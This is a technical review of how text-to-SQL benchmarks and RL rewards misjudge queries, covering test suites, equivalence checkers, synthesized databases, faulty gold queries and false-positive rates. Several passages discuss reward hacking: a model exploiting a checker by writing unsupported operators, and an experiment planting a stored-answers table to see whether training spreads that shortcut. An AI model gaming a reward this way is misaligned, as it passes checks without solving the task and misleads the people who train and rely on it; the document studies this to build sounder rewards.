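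Finally, the checker may fail to reach a result because it doesn't support a query or runs out of time. SpotIt counts these queries as correct, so the accuracy it reports can still include false positives. If a reward function also accepts them, the model could learn to exploit this, for instance by writing unsupported operators. Rejecting them would penalize correct queries that need a window function. A developer can avoid both problems by running such queries on a test suite or on counterexamples from other rollouts.

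### Generating data for both queries

ParSEval can also generate rows that cover the cases in both the gold query and the model's query. It then runs both queries on those rows, without attempting a formal proof. The database engine evaluates the SQL, so unusual functions cause fewer problems than they would in a proof.

To compare the methods, Chen and colleagues labelled 1,534 pairs of gold and model queries from BIRD by hand and found 979 that were not equivalent. They then measured how many of these each method identified. For this test, Zhong and colleagues' program generated databases from both queries instead of only the gold one.

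| Method | Non-equivalent pairs found | Average time per pair |
|---|---|---|
| SQLSolver | 27.9% | 57 seconds |
| VeriEQL, original version | 46.2% | 97 seconds |
| Random databases, as in a distilled test suite | 76.3% | 167 seconds |
| ParSEval | 91.0% | 8 seconds |

VeriEQL's figure is low largely because of the queries it can't encode. For example, it supported fewer than 1% of queries that convert between data types. SpotIt would probably do better because it addresses some of these gaps, but Chen and colleagues did not test it. The 979 pairs also include queries that already fail on BIRD's own databases, so a reward would reject them without a checker.

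They also used ParSEval to build a test suite from the gold queries alone. This suite failed to catch 41 non-equivalent queries, compared with 180 for BIRD's original databases, and took up 88 MB instead of 1.7 GB. Some of the 41 joined a table that the gold query doesn't use, for which ParSEval had generated no rows. ParSEval could distinguish these queries from the gold ones when it was given both.

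In an interactive version of ParSEval, Chen, Miao and colleagues let users choose between set and multiset matching and switch key constraints on or off. Users can therefore see which verdicts depend on these choices.

### Databases written by a language model

SynSQL generates data without taking either query as input. Habibollah and Rafiei show the result of its three stages for a BIRD question about which racetrack hosted the most recent Formula 1 race.

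1. **Selecting columns.** The program asks a language model three times, with different amounts of randomness, which columns the question needs, and keeps every column that comes up. It then adds up to three related ones. For the racing question, this reduces the schema from 94 columns in 13 tables to 9 columns in two.
2. **Writing rows.** The language model fills the tables with realistic data and has instructions to include difficult cases. A simple program removes columns that don't exist and fills gaps with NULL.
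3. **Reviewing the data.** The scoring described in the previous section also covers how well the rows fit the question and its notes, and whether they include difficult cases.

The finished database lists 15 races at five circuits from 2022 to 2024 and takes up 20 KB, compared with about 22 MB for the original. The most recent race was in Austin in October 2024, but the race with the highest ID was at Monza in September. A query that sorts by ID instead of date therefore returns the wrong circuit, as does one that sorts dates in the wrong direction. No two races share a date, so the data can't be used to detect mistakes in handling ties.

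Habibollah and Rafiei call a database successful if the gold query returns at least one row on it. SynSQL's best success rate on the SQLite part of Spider 2.0 was 80.0%, close to its 82% on BIRD. The language model that achieved 82% on BIRD achieved only 69.4% there when it wrote rows for the whole schema in one step, without the first and third stages.

In 40 of the 84 SynSQL failures examined from a sample of 500 BIRD questions, the first stage had left out a table or column that the gold query uses. In one of these, SynSQL wrote the codes of card sets into the `cards` table, but the gold query reads them from a table of translations. In the other 44, the values didn't match the gold query's filters, for example because SynSQL wrote `owner` where the gold query filters on `OWNER`. In 17 of those 44, the mismatch arose because BIRD's questions or notes were ambiguous or spelled a value differently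 from the gold query.

The success rate is a poor measure of whether a database exposes wrong queries, because a single row is enough to count as a success. Systems' scores on the new databases are a better indication. Five systems matched the gold result for 65.7% to 73.1% of BIRD questions on SynSQL's databases and for 66.8% to 72.1% on the original ones, so the new databases alone are hardly stricter. Habibollah and Rafiei require a query to match on both, which catches wrong queries that pass on only one and lowers every system's score.

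For training, SynSQL would need to write a database only once per question, and every rollout for that question could reuse it. But the developer should discard any database on which the gold query returns nothing.

Habibollah and Rafiei suggest that people could check the answers by hand when there is no gold query to supply them, since the databases are small enough to read.

The table compares the three approaches. In each of them, a faulty gold query can still lead to the wrong verdict.

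| | Distilled test suite | Bounded checker | Synthesized database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | The gold query and the schema, plus time to generate many random databases in advance | Both queries, the schema's constraints and a solver run for each new model query | The question, the schema and a language model, plus the gold query for grading |
| Catches | Small departures from the gold query, and many other errors that the same rows expose | Any difference that appears on tables of up to $K$ rows, including conditions that only the model wrote | Errors that show up on realistic, varied rows |
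| Misses | Conditions that only the model wrote, and errors that need a rare combination of rows | Errors that need larger tables, and errors in queries it can't encode or finish checking | Cases that the language model didn't think to include |
| May wrongly reject | Queries that differ from the gold query only on impossible data | Queries that differ only on impossible data, unless someone supplies the missing constraints | Correct queries that rely on a column or spelling missing from the new database |

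## How much false positives inflate reported accuracy

Published text-to-SQL systems lose 2 to 14 points of accuracy when researchers regrade them with test suites, equivalence checkers or generated databases. Some of this drop comes from false positives, but some comes from correct queries that fail the stricter check because the gold query is wrong. Excluding these queries considerably lowers the estimate of how much false positives inflate accuracy.

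### Points and shares

Papers report inflation in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a system answers $N$ questions, its queries match the gold result on the original database for $A$ of them, and a stricter check then rejects $L$ of those $A$. The inflation in points is $L/N$, and the lucky share is $L/A$. The two are linked by execution accuracy:

$$\frac{L}{N} = \frac{A}{N}\times\frac{L}{A}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{inflation} = \text{EX}\times\text{lucky share}.$$

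Rai and colleagues regraded queries that a system based on Anthropic's Claude had written for Spider's 1,034 development questions. On the original databases, 833 queries matched, but 124 of these failed on at least one database in the test suite. False positives therefore made up 14.9% of the matches and inflated accuracy by 12.0 points, from 68.6% to 80.6%.

A third measure is the share of wrong queries that passed. According to the suite, 325 of the Claude system's queries were wrong, and 124 of those (38%) passed. The pass rates for deliberately buggy queries in earlier sections also measure this share, so they are not comparable with either of the first two measures.

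A weak system can have a high lucky share and still gain few points from luck. Rai and colleagues' own small model, after supervised fine-tuning, had a lucky share of 24.4% on the same suite. Its test-suite accuracy was 29.1%, which implies an EX of about 38.5% and an inflation of about 9 points, less than the Claude system's. Leaderboard readers will mostly care about the points, but the lucky share matters more to someone building a reward because it is the fraction of positive rewards that go to wrong queries.

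### Test suites on Spider

Zhong and colleagues made the first large measurement in 2020, on the 21 Spider leaderboard submissions they used to test their suite. EX was higher than test-suite accuracy by 6.5 points on average and by 9.0 points for the worst-affected system. For a system with an EX of 65%, 6.5 points would mean a lucky share of 10%. The gap widened with the difficulty of the question:

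| Spider questions | Average inflation (points) | Highest of the 21 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Medium | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Hard | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Extra-hard | 11.0 | 17.6 |
| All | 6.5 | 9.0 |

Harder questions have longer gold queries, with more parts that a model can get wrong without changing the result.

Overall, the 21 systems ranked almost the same on the original databases as on the suite. Zhong and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely. Tau was 0.98 for all questions and 0.82 for the extra-hard ones, which means that roughly 2 of the 210 pairs were in the wrong order on the whole set and 19 on the extra-hard questions. The original databases underrated four submissions the most. Each scored lower than at least four other systems on those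 databases but higher than the same systems on the suite.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, since the best of those systems scored not much above 70%. In 2026, Rai and colleagues applied the same suite to eight later sets of published predictions, using a strict comparison rule:

| System | EX (rank) | TS (rank) | Inflation (points) | Lucky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL | 82.7% (1) | 75.3% (2) | 7.4 | 8.9% |
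| RESDSQL | 82.6% (2) | 75.8% (1) | 6.8 | 8.2% |
| DIN | 81.5% (3) | 72.2% (4) | 9.3 | 11.4% |
| Claude | 80.6% (4) | 68.6% (6) | 12.0 | 14.9% |
| Graphix | 79.9% (5) | 73.4% (3) | 6.5 | 8.1% |
| C3 | 79.7% (6) | 68.5% (7) | 11.2 | 14.1% |
| RASAT+PICARD | 76.5% (7) | 70.1% (5) | 6.4 | 8.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.3% (8) | 64.7% (8) | 7.6 | 10.6% |

Only the last-place system keeps its rank. The top two swap places over a half-point difference, which is too small to mean much. But Claude's fall below Graphix and RASAT+PICARD is too large for a handful of questions to explain.

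The lucky shares are upper bounds, because ties and ambiguous gold queries cause some of the failures. The bounds are probably looser for the five systems that prompt a general language model than for the three fine-tuned on Spider (Graphix, RESDSQL and RASAT+PICARD), which have the lowest shares. Fine-tuning teaches a model the annotators' habits, such as using `LIMIT 1` where two rows might tie. A prompted model may handle the tie differently and fail the suite with a query that most users would accept.

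The small model's lucky share was 18.3% before training and between 23.6% and 28.3% in its trained versions, higher than that of any of these systems. It answers most Spider questions wrongly, so it produces many more wrong queries that could be accepted by luck.

### Regrading BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD has no standard test suite, so the evidence there comes from SpotIt, which searches for counterexample databases, and SynSQL, which has a language model write new databases. Klopfenstein and colleagues ran SpotIt on queries from ten systems near the top of BIRD's leaderboard. For the best of these systems, the 32-billion-parameter version of CSC-SQL, SpotIt refuted 207 of the 1,094 accepted queries (18.9%). This lowered the system's accuracy from 71.32% to 57.82% and moved it from first place to fourth.

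Across the ten systems, accuracy drops by 9.8 to 13.5 points when SpotIt checks each system separately, and by 10.2 to 14.3 points when it also tests every counterexample on the other systems' queries. The next table uses the second, stricter version. It also includes a later regrading by Tremante and colleagues with SpotIt+, which excludes databases that contradict patterns in BIRD's data. For four of the systems, the table also shows the drops that Habibollah and Rafiei measured with SynSQL. Ranks are in brackets.

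| System | EX on BIRD | Drop with SpotIt | Drop with SpotIt+ | Drop with SynSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.3% (1) | 13.5 (4) | 7.9 (2) | 9.1 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2) | 11.4 (1) | 7.0 (1) | |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3) | 14.3 (6) | 8.8 (5) | 8.8 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4) | 10.2 (2) | 6.1 (3) | |
| CSC-SQL, 7B | 69.2% (5) | 11.2 (3) | 6.9 (4) | |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7% (6) | 11.9 (5) | 7.1 (6) | 7.4 |
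| OmniSQL | 66.9% (7) | 12.8 (7) | 7.6 (7) | 8.2 |
| GSR | 66.5% (8) | 12.8 (8) | 7.6 (8) | |
| CHESS | 63.6% (9) | 11.3 (9) | 7.2 (9) | |
| SLM-SQL | 63.4% (10) | 12.5 (10) | 7.9 (10) | |

The top system's drop shrinks by 5.6 points between the two SpotIt columns, from 13.5 to 7.9. Only 3.3 of those points come from the added constraints. Another 1.0 comes from leaving out the shared counterexamples, and the remaining 1.3 come from a difference between two runs of plain SpotIt, which gave this system 58.80% in the first study and 60.10% in the second. All ten systems scored 1.0 to 1.4 points higher in the second run, and the later study doesn't explain why.

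The new rankings also depend on small differences. With SpotIt, the 7-billion-parameter CSC-SQL scores 0.13 points higher than the 32-billion-parameter version, a difference of two questions out of 1,533. With SpotIt+, the larger model is back in second place, two questions behind GenaSQL-2. The evidence for Alpha-SQL's fall from third place is stronger, because Alpha-SQL loses the most points under both SpotIt and SpotIt+.

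SpotIt+ and SynSQL work quite differently, yet the accuracy drops they find for the four shared systems differ by at most 1.2 points. This is some evidence that SpotIt+'s counterexamples don't just come from unusual databases. The agreement doesn't test whether the gold queries are correct, because both methods treat the gold query's result as the right answer.

Across the versions of SynSQL, accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.1 points on BIRD, 2.4 to 6.1 on Spider and 3.0 to 14.1 on the SQLite part of Spider 2.0 when results also had to match on SynSQL's databases. On Spider, C3 was a quarter of a point ahead of Graphix on the original databases but more than two points behind with SynSQL's databases added. Graphix also scores higher than C3 on Rai and colleagues' test suite.

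The size of the drop depends on how well the new data expose wrong queries. When the language model wrote the rows in one step, without SynSQL's other stages, the same BIRD systems lost only 2.6 to 3.9 points. On those databases alone, CSC-SQL matched the gold result for 82.2% of questions, compared with 71.1% on BIRD's own data. One reason is that the gold query more often returned nothing, so a wrong query could easily match it by accident. The full method reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so SynSQL probably misses some false positives.

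Spider 2.0 has the largest relative drops in accuracy and the least reliable numbers. SpotIt refuted 16 of the 46 OmniSQL queries that had passed, lowering OmniSQL's score from 34.1% to 22.2%, and 8 of the 57 from GPT-5, lowering its score from 42.2% to 36.3%. SpotIt can encode only about 28 of these OmniSQL queries and 29 of the GPT-5 queries, and it counts the rest as correct. Among the queries it could check, it refuted more than half of OmniSQL's and more than a quarter of GPT-5's.

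With SynSQL, GPT-5.4's score fell from 40.0% to 25.9%, a loss of 19 of its 54 accepted queries. But OmniSQL's starting score in the same study is 12.6%, while Klopfenstein and colleagues report 34.1% for it on the same 135 questions. Differences in set-up evidently affect these scores more than false positives do.

### When the gold query is wrong

SpotIt can refute a model's query because the gold query is wrong or the question is ambiguous. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 queries by the top system, CSC-SQL, for which SpotIt had found a counterexample. The gold query was wrong in 64% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the model's query was the main problem in only 26%.

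One of the ambiguous questions asks how many male patients tested between 1995 and 1997 and diagnosed with Behcet's disease did not stay in hospital. The gold query counts examinations and the model's query counts distinct patients, but both return 2. Klopfenstein and colleagues accept either reading because a hospital might want to know its workload. A stricter reviewer would say that "how many patients" means patients and consider the gold query wrong, so the division between the last two categories depends somewhat on the reviewer's judgment.

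On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test, but SpotIt then refuted every one of their queries. The gold query was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in only 2.

These checks allow a rough estimate of how much luck contributed to CSC-SQL's score. If 26% of its 207 refuted queries are real errors, that makes

$$207 \times 0.26 \approx 54 \text{ queries}, \qquad \frac{54}{1533} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

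The sample contained only 13 real errors, so the 95% interval for their share is wide, at about 16% to 40%. That range corresponds to 33 to 82 queries, or 2.1 to 5.3 percentage points. Using the point estimate, the system's score without lucky queries would be about 67.8% rather than 57.8%, and its lucky share would be about 5% rather than 19%. Counting the ambiguous questions as errors too would raise the estimate to 4.9 points.

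The interval covers only sampling error. SpotIt cannot encode about 5% of this system's accepted queries and misses errors that appear only when a table has more than five rows, so the true figure could be higher. When the gold query is faulty, the model's query can also be wrong, but the sample records only the main reason for each disagreement. The estimate does not extend to the other nine systems, because nobody sampled their refuted queries in this way.

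The estimate also leaves out wrong queries that repeat the gold query's mistake. No counterexample separates them from the gold query, so finding them requires correcting the gold queries and grading again.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked 100 random questions from BIRD's development set for annotation errors. An AI agent ran test queries against the database and reported suspected errors, and people decided which reports were right. They corrected 48 of the 100 questions. For 41 of those, they changed the gold query, sometimes together with the question's wording or notes.

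The reviewers also added rows to the database for six questions because a wrong query still returned the right result. One of these questions is about the slowest third lap in the history of the French Grand Prix. The original gold query sorted lap times as text, which puts an 11-minute lap before a 2-minute one because the character 1 comes before 2. The existing data didn't expose the mistake, so the reviewers added a lap of 11:00.365.

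They then ran 16 systems on the original and the corrected questions. On average, 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of about 8 points. Some of the gain comes from clearer questions, since the systems wrote new queries for the corrected set. Twelve systems improved and four declined. CHESS rose most, from 62% to 81%, and a fine-tuned CodeS model fell from 56% to 52%.

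The two extremes have a common cause. Several gold queries counted rows without the `DISTINCT` that the question required. CHESS included it and was marked wrong. On two of the questions, CodeS omitted it, as the annotators had, and was marked correct until the gold queries were fixed. Copying the annotators' mistakes inflates a score just as matching the gold result by luck does, and testing on more databases won't catch it unless the gold query is also corrected.

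The corrections moved systems by five places on average and by up to nine. CHESS went from seventh to a tie for first. Sampling error alone doesn't explain these changes, though 100 questions is a small sample for ranking 16 systems. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample.

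Jin and colleagues found annotation errors in 52.8% of a larger set of 498 BIRD questions and in 62.8% of the 121 Snowflake questions in Spider 2.0 that have public gold queries. The most common cause was misunderstanding the data or schema, such as treating everyone who edited a post as its owner.

Faulty gold queries also limit how high a correct system can score. On 294 BIRD development questions, CSC-SQL and at least eight of the other nine systems failed under EX. Klopfenstein and colleagues estimate that if shared failure indicates a faulty gold query as reliably here as it did for the 36 questions above, even a perfect system might not score much above 80%.

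### Correct queries marked wrong

Test suites and SpotIt check only queries that already match on the original database, so they can only lower a score. In *FLEX*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) examined both false positives and false negatives. They took 200 queries that the systems SuperSQL and TA-ACL had written for BIRD, 100 that EX had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. Three of the researchers judged each query against the question, not only against the gold query, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 21 of the accepted queries to be wrong and 17 of the rejected ones to be right.

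If $a$ is a system's execution accuracy, these rates imply a corrected accuracy of

$$a\,(1-0.21) + (1-a)\times 0.17.$$

Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected queries cancel out at an EX of about 45%. Above that, EX overstates accuracy on balance, because more queries are accepted and fewer are rejected. Correcting for both errors would lower SuperSQL's EX from 57.4% to 52.6%, subtracting about 12 points for wrongly accepted queries and adding about 7 for wrongly rejected ones. With samples of 100, the 95% interval for the net error runs from roughly 10 points too high to 1 point too low, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

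The 21% is much higher than the 5% estimated above for CSC-SQL. The systems differ, and Kim and colleagues' reviewers could also mark a query wrong when it agreed with a faulty gold query. The reviewers were also strict, and at least once too strict. In one of the four printed examples of a false positive, they marked the model's query wrong because it uses `COUNT(*)` where the gold query uses `COUNT(charternum)`, and charter numbers can be NULL. But both queries also require `charternum = '00D4'`, which excludes rows with a NULL charter number, so they are equivalent.

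FLEX automates this review with a language model as judge. The judge receives the question, the schema, BIRD's notes and both queries. If the results match, it checks for errors that the data might hide, such as a missing filter or duplicate rows, without being shown the results, because identical tables made it too lenient. If the results differ, it receives both tables and checks whether the difference is acceptable or the gold query is wrong. The judge still depends on the gold query. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale up to 100, it scored 87 against the human reviewers with the gold query and 29 without it, compared with 62 for EX.

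Kim and colleagues then used GPT-4o to regrade 50 sets of results, 30 on Spider and 20 on BIRD. Scores rose by 2.6 points on average on both benchmarks. These scores imply that EX is too harsh overall, but the human sample suggests it is too lenient on systems like SuperSQL, whose score rose from 57.4% to 64.1% under GPT-4o's grading.

GPT-4o's errors as a judge may explain part of the conflict. Its verdicts matched the reviewers' on 99 of the 100 rejected queries but on only 88 of the 100 accepted ones. In one case, a model's query averaged writing scores by school name, which would merge two schools that share a name. The reviewers marked it wrong, but GPT-4o marked it correct. A judge that misses false positives but catches nearly every false negative will raise scores. However, GPT-4o was right when it disagreed with the reviewers about the charter numbers.

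On Spider and on BIRD's simple and moderate questions, the judge found more correct queries marked wrong than wrong queries marked correct. It found the reverse on BIRD's challenging questions, which matches the pattern Zhong and colleagues found in 2020. A benchmark score can therefore be about right on average but too high on the hardest questions.

False negatives also distort comparisons between types of system. On BIRD, six variants of DAIL-SQL, which prompts a general language model, scored 4.5 to 5.9 points higher under FLEX than under EX, while four fine-tuned CodeS models changed by −1.3 to +0.5 points. On Spider, DIN-SQL, another prompted system, rose from ninth place to second under FLEX. Kim and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuned models learning to return the same columns in the same order as the gold queries, so EX rejects fewer of their correct queries.

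They found similar rates of false positives in prompted and fine-tuned systems. If that is right, the prompted systems in Rai and colleagues' Spider results had higher lucky shares partly because the test suite also rejects acceptable queries that differ from what the annotators usually write.

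## How many training rewards are false, and what they teach

To see how a lucky query affects training, suppose a model writes eight queries for the question about Ana Ruiz's average order. Four correctly average her order totals. Two average the prices of single items and return the correct answer, 15, by luck. The last two leave out the condition on her name and return the wrong number.

| Rollouts | Single-database reward | Advantage | Reward under a perfect check | Advantage |
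|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 lucky | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

The single-database reward accepts six of the eight queries. The rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each accepted query gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = 0.58. A perfect check accepts only the four correct queries. The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.5, so the correct queries get an advantage of +1, and the incorrect queries that had passed by luck get −1.

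If the last two queries had also been correct, all eight would have passed. Every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, even though a quarter of its queries were wrong. A perfect check would give the six correct queries advantages of +0.58 and the two lucky ones −1.73.

Groups often provide no signal when the questions are easy for the model. Rai and colleagues replayed the logged results of one of their retail runs and found that the single-database reward would have produced non-zero advantages in only 26 of 240 groups, and a reward that also used hidden copies in 28. In a run on harder questions, the single-database reward would have produced them in 53 groups and the reward with hidden copies in 105.

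### One positive reward in three

*ReViSQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which also corrected BIRD's training questions, measured false rewards while training Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6. Over 300 training steps, VeriEQL, the bounded equivalence checker, found that between 28.8% and 38.4% of the rewarded queries it tested were not equivalent to the reference query, with an average of 32.8%. The rate didn't fall as the model improved.

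The measurement does not fully support Thinking Machines' conclusion that "nearly one time in three, the reward reinforced the wrong query". A positive reward reinforces nothing if every query in the group passes, and a query that VeriEQL refutes isn't always wrong.

The error rate depends on the checker's settings. Zhu and colleagues allowed two rows per table, reduced all column types to integers and text, and stopped each check after 30 seconds. Their description of the settings doesn't mention whether the checker was given the tables' keys, whether anyone re-ran its counterexamples in SQLite, or whether it handled duplicate rows as the grading did.

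| Choice | Effect on the measured rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two rows per table | Too low | Some errors need three or more rows |
| 30-second limit | Too low | A check that runs out of time doesn't count as a refutation |
| Unsupported queries | Too low | They don't count as refutations either |
| Two column types | Could go either way | The solver misses some real differences and may invent others |
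| Keys, if the checker didn't have them | Too high | The solver can use databases that the keys forbid |
| Counterexamples, if nobody re-ran them | Too high | Some come from mistakes in the solver's model of SQL |
| Duplicates, if the checker was stricter than the grading | Too high | It refutes queries that the grading rule deliberately accepts |

The row limit and the time limit probably matter little. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the row limit for SpotIt, most of the gain came from going from one row to two. Two rows are also enough to expose the error about Ana Ruiz, since it appears with a single order of two items. The median SpotIt search that found a counterexample took less than 0.6 seconds in every configuration of the later study.

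Queries that VeriEQL cannot encode matter more. The original version failed to encode about 13% to 15% of the accepted BIRD queries that Klopfenstein and colleagues tried. If that share was the same in training, VeriEQL refuted about 38% of the queries it could check.

### Refutations of correct queries

Keys could have a large effect in the other direction. VeriEQL takes them as a separate input, alongside the schema. Zhu and colleagues describe extracting each table's schema from the database file but mention only the columns and their types. Here are two ways to list the titles that the bookshop has sold:

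```sql
SELECT title FROM items

SELECT items.title
FROM items
JOIN orders ON orders.order_id = items.order_id
```

The join is unnecessary but harmless because every item belongs to exactly one order. Without the keys, the solver could generate an item with no order, or two orders with the same number, and refute a correct query.

Re-running the counterexamples in SQLite would catch errors in the solver's model of SQL, but it would not catch impossible databases, because the two queries would still return different results on them. In the SpotIt tests, 4% to 7% of the counterexamples failed this check. Removing the same share here would lower the rate from 32.8% to about 31%.

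The original VeriEQL may produce more false counterexamples than SpotIt because it represents dates and text as integers. He et al. suggest treating functions on dates and text as unknown functions. In the BIRD question about patients with Behcet's disease, the gold query extracts the year with `STRFTIME` and requires it to be between 1995 and 1997. The model's query compares the full date with 1 January 1995 and 31 December 1997. Both conditions select the same days, but a solver that treats `STRFTIME` as an unknown function could assign the year 2005 to a date in 1996 and report a difference.

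Reducing columns to integers can also hide errors. For example, `rating > 4` and `rating >= 5` select the same rows unless a rating falls between 4 and 5.

Zhu and colleagues grade most questions by comparing results as sets, which ignores duplicate rows, while VeriEQL compares them as multisets or ordered lists. A query that returns a title twice instead of once can therefore earn the reward and still count as a false positive.

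The mismatch is worse for questions graded by the subset rule, such as one that asks for any paper by a certain author. The gold query returns all of the author's papers, so by design it is not equivalent to a correct query that returns only one. If the checker compared the two directly, it would reject the correct query after finding a database in which the author has two papers.

Two queries can also differ only when no rows match. To find the price of the most expensive dictionary, one query might use `MAX(price)` and another might sort by price and keep the first row. If the shop has no dictionaries, the first returns a row containing `NULL` and the second returns no rows. Klopfenstein and colleagues set their solver to ignore such differences. Zhu and colleagues don't mention doing so.

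SpotIt gives some idea of the combined effect. It uses the declared keys, re-runs its counterexamples and is designed to follow BIRD's set rule. It refuted 14% to 19% of the accepted queries from each of the ten systems on BIRD. With the extra constraints of SpotIt+, which exclude many unrealistic databases, the range was 9% to 13%.

Both ranges also include many correct queries that disagreed with faulty gold queries. Such queries should be rarer in the ReViSQL measurement, which, according to Thinking Machines, came after the training data was corrected. Its rate should therefore be lower than SpotIt's, but it is about twice as high.

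However, the corrections could have raised the number of real false positives. For example, the corrected gold queries return all tied rows. A model's query that still uses `LIMIT 1` returns the same result if the data contain no ties, but it is no longer equivalent to the gold query. The corrected queries also exclude missing values more often and contain about three times as many subqueries, so the model has more chances to make a mistake.

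The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 32.8%. Based on the comparison with SpotIt, I think the settings probably inflate the figure substantially, but Zhu and colleagues print only one refuted query and no hand-checked sample. Reviewing a hundred refuted queries, with their counterexamples, would show how many were really wrong.

The rate may have stayed flat over the 300 steps because the reward doesn't favour correct queries over lucky ones. Suppose a model's queries for a question are correct 40% of the time, lucky 20% and wrong 40%, and each update multiplies the chances of all accepted queries by the same factor. Training will eventually eliminate the wrong queries and leave 67% correct and 33% lucky. The reward rises from 60% to 100%, but a third of the accepted queries are lucky throughout. A checker that wrongly refutes a fixed share of correct queries would also produce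 a flat rate.

### A lower rate on retail questions

Rai and colleagues found far fewer false rewards when they trained their small model on synthetic retail questions. In every main run, 84% to 88% of the rollouts passed on the original database, and 5% to 8% of the passing rollouts failed on a hidden copy. The databases had just 50 customers each, which should have made lucky matches more common.

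The rate is low partly because the model had already seen worked examples for eight of the 11 training question templates during supervised fine-tuning. On questions from seven new templates, the same fine-tuned model matched the gold result on the original database in 14.5% of attempts, but matched it on both the original and all four test copies in only 9.4%. About 35% of its passes were therefore lucky. The lucky share depends heavily on how often the model can write the correct query.

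This doesn't explain the high rate for Kimi-K2.6, a much stronger model. After training on the corrected data alone, it scored 88.55% on BIRD questions with corrected gold queries.

Differences between the checks probably explain more. Nearly all the retail training questions had two hidden copies of the database, which Rai and colleagues chose because they exposed known bugs. For three of the four bug families, the copies caught 401 of the 420 buggy queries that had passed on the original database. But a query with an unfamiliar error could still match the gold query's result on all three databases, whereas a solver searches for any small database on which the two queries return different results.

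The hidden copies also follow the shop's business rules, so they can't expose a query that goes wrong only on impossible orders or payments. The retail reward already compared duplicates strictly, so some queries that count as false positives in the ReViSQL measurement would have failed the retail study's first check and never entered its count.

### Whether training spreads lucky queries

Rai and colleagues also tracked how many rollouts passed on the original database but failed on a hidden copy. The shares in this table are of all rollouts, not only those that passed:

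| Questions | Reward used in training | First ten steps | Last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | Single database | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Main set | With hidden copies | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| Hard set | Single database | 58.8% | 72.9% |
| Hard set | With hidden copies | 52.9% | 53.3% |

The fall in the first row is small and could easily be chance, since ten steps contain 240 rollouts and the number of lucky ones went from 25 to 18. Rai and colleagues also report a fall from 10.7% to 5.9% of passes for this run. The 5.9% figure can't cover the same ten steps, because lucky rollouts were 7.5% of all rollouts in those steps, and their share of passes can't be lower than that.

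Lucky rollouts rise more on the hard questions, from 141 to 175. These 36 questions were chosen so that 89% of the fine-tuned model's passes on them were lucky. Each row comes from a single run, so another run might give a different result.

Still, the contrast makes sense because a bad habit, such as counting orders instead of customers, can earn the reward on one question and lose it on the next. On a varied set of questions, the failures can outweigh the lucky passes and discourage the habit, even without a stricter check. If the habit earns the reward on nearly every question, training does little to discourage it.

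With hidden copies, the share of lucky queries on the hard questions stayed about the same. The stricter reward gives lucky queries 0, but if none of the six attempts in a group is correct, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

### An experiment with planted answers

Rai and colleagues also tested whether training would spread a shortcut they had planted. They gave every database a `saved_reports` table containing the correct answers to half of that database's questions. The hidden copies had the same table with the same answers, even where the correct answer had changed. A model that read its answer from the table could earn the single-database reward, but it would fail on any copy where that answer was out of date.

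After ordinary fine-tuning, the model never used the table in 360 rollouts. Rai and colleagues therefore taught the model to use it by adding a lookup to 35 of the 353 fine-tuning examples. The model then read the stored answers in 16.9% of its attempts at test questions.

Reinforcement learning largely removed the behavior under both rewards. On test questions, the share fell to 2.1% with the single-database reward and to 1.5% with the stricter one. During training, it fell from 10.4% of rollouts to 1.7% with the single-database reward and from 9.6% to zero with the stricter one.

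Rai and colleagues' explanation is that the shortcut never earned a higher reward than solving the problem. The single-database reward accepted 39 of the 60 training attempts that used the table, an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for the other attempts. The stricter reward accepted none of 26 such attempts.

GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group, which puts reading a stored answer at a disadvantage on questions the model can already solve. If five of six rollouts solve a question and the sixth reads a stored answer, the sixth gets an advantage of zero when that answer is right, because all six pass, and −2.24 when it is wrong. If the other five fail, a correct stored answer would get +2.24. Rai and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the experiment with questions that the model can't solve. Their pilot used one run per reward and didn't test that case.

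### The errors behind the rewards

Rai and colleagues read 48 wrong attempts, drawn in equal numbers from the fine-tuned model and two versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The table lists the errors in all 48 and in the 18 that earned the reward by luck.

| Error | All 48 attempts | The 18 lucky ones |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the order date instead of the payment date | 11 | 4 |
| Looks for a category in the wrong column or invents a value | 7 | 0 |
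| Adds a status filter | 6 | 5 |
| Doesn't select the latest row | 5 | 2 |
| Averages over items instead of orders | 5 | 0 |
| Leaves out invoice adjustments | 4 | 3 |
| Doesn't run | 4 | 0 |
| Counts rows instead of adding up quantities | 3 | 3 |
| Uses the wrong table or makes no sense | 3 | 1 |

All were ordinary errors, not attempts to exploit the reward. The reward accepted five of the six queries with an extra status filter and none of the five that averaged over items. Zhu and colleagues use the averaging error to illustrate false rewards, so whether the same mistake is rewarded can depend on the dataset.

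The sample is too small to rule out hacks. A successful hack would appear among the 18 lucky attempts. None of them was a hack, but that is compatible with hacks making up to about 15% of all lucky attempts.

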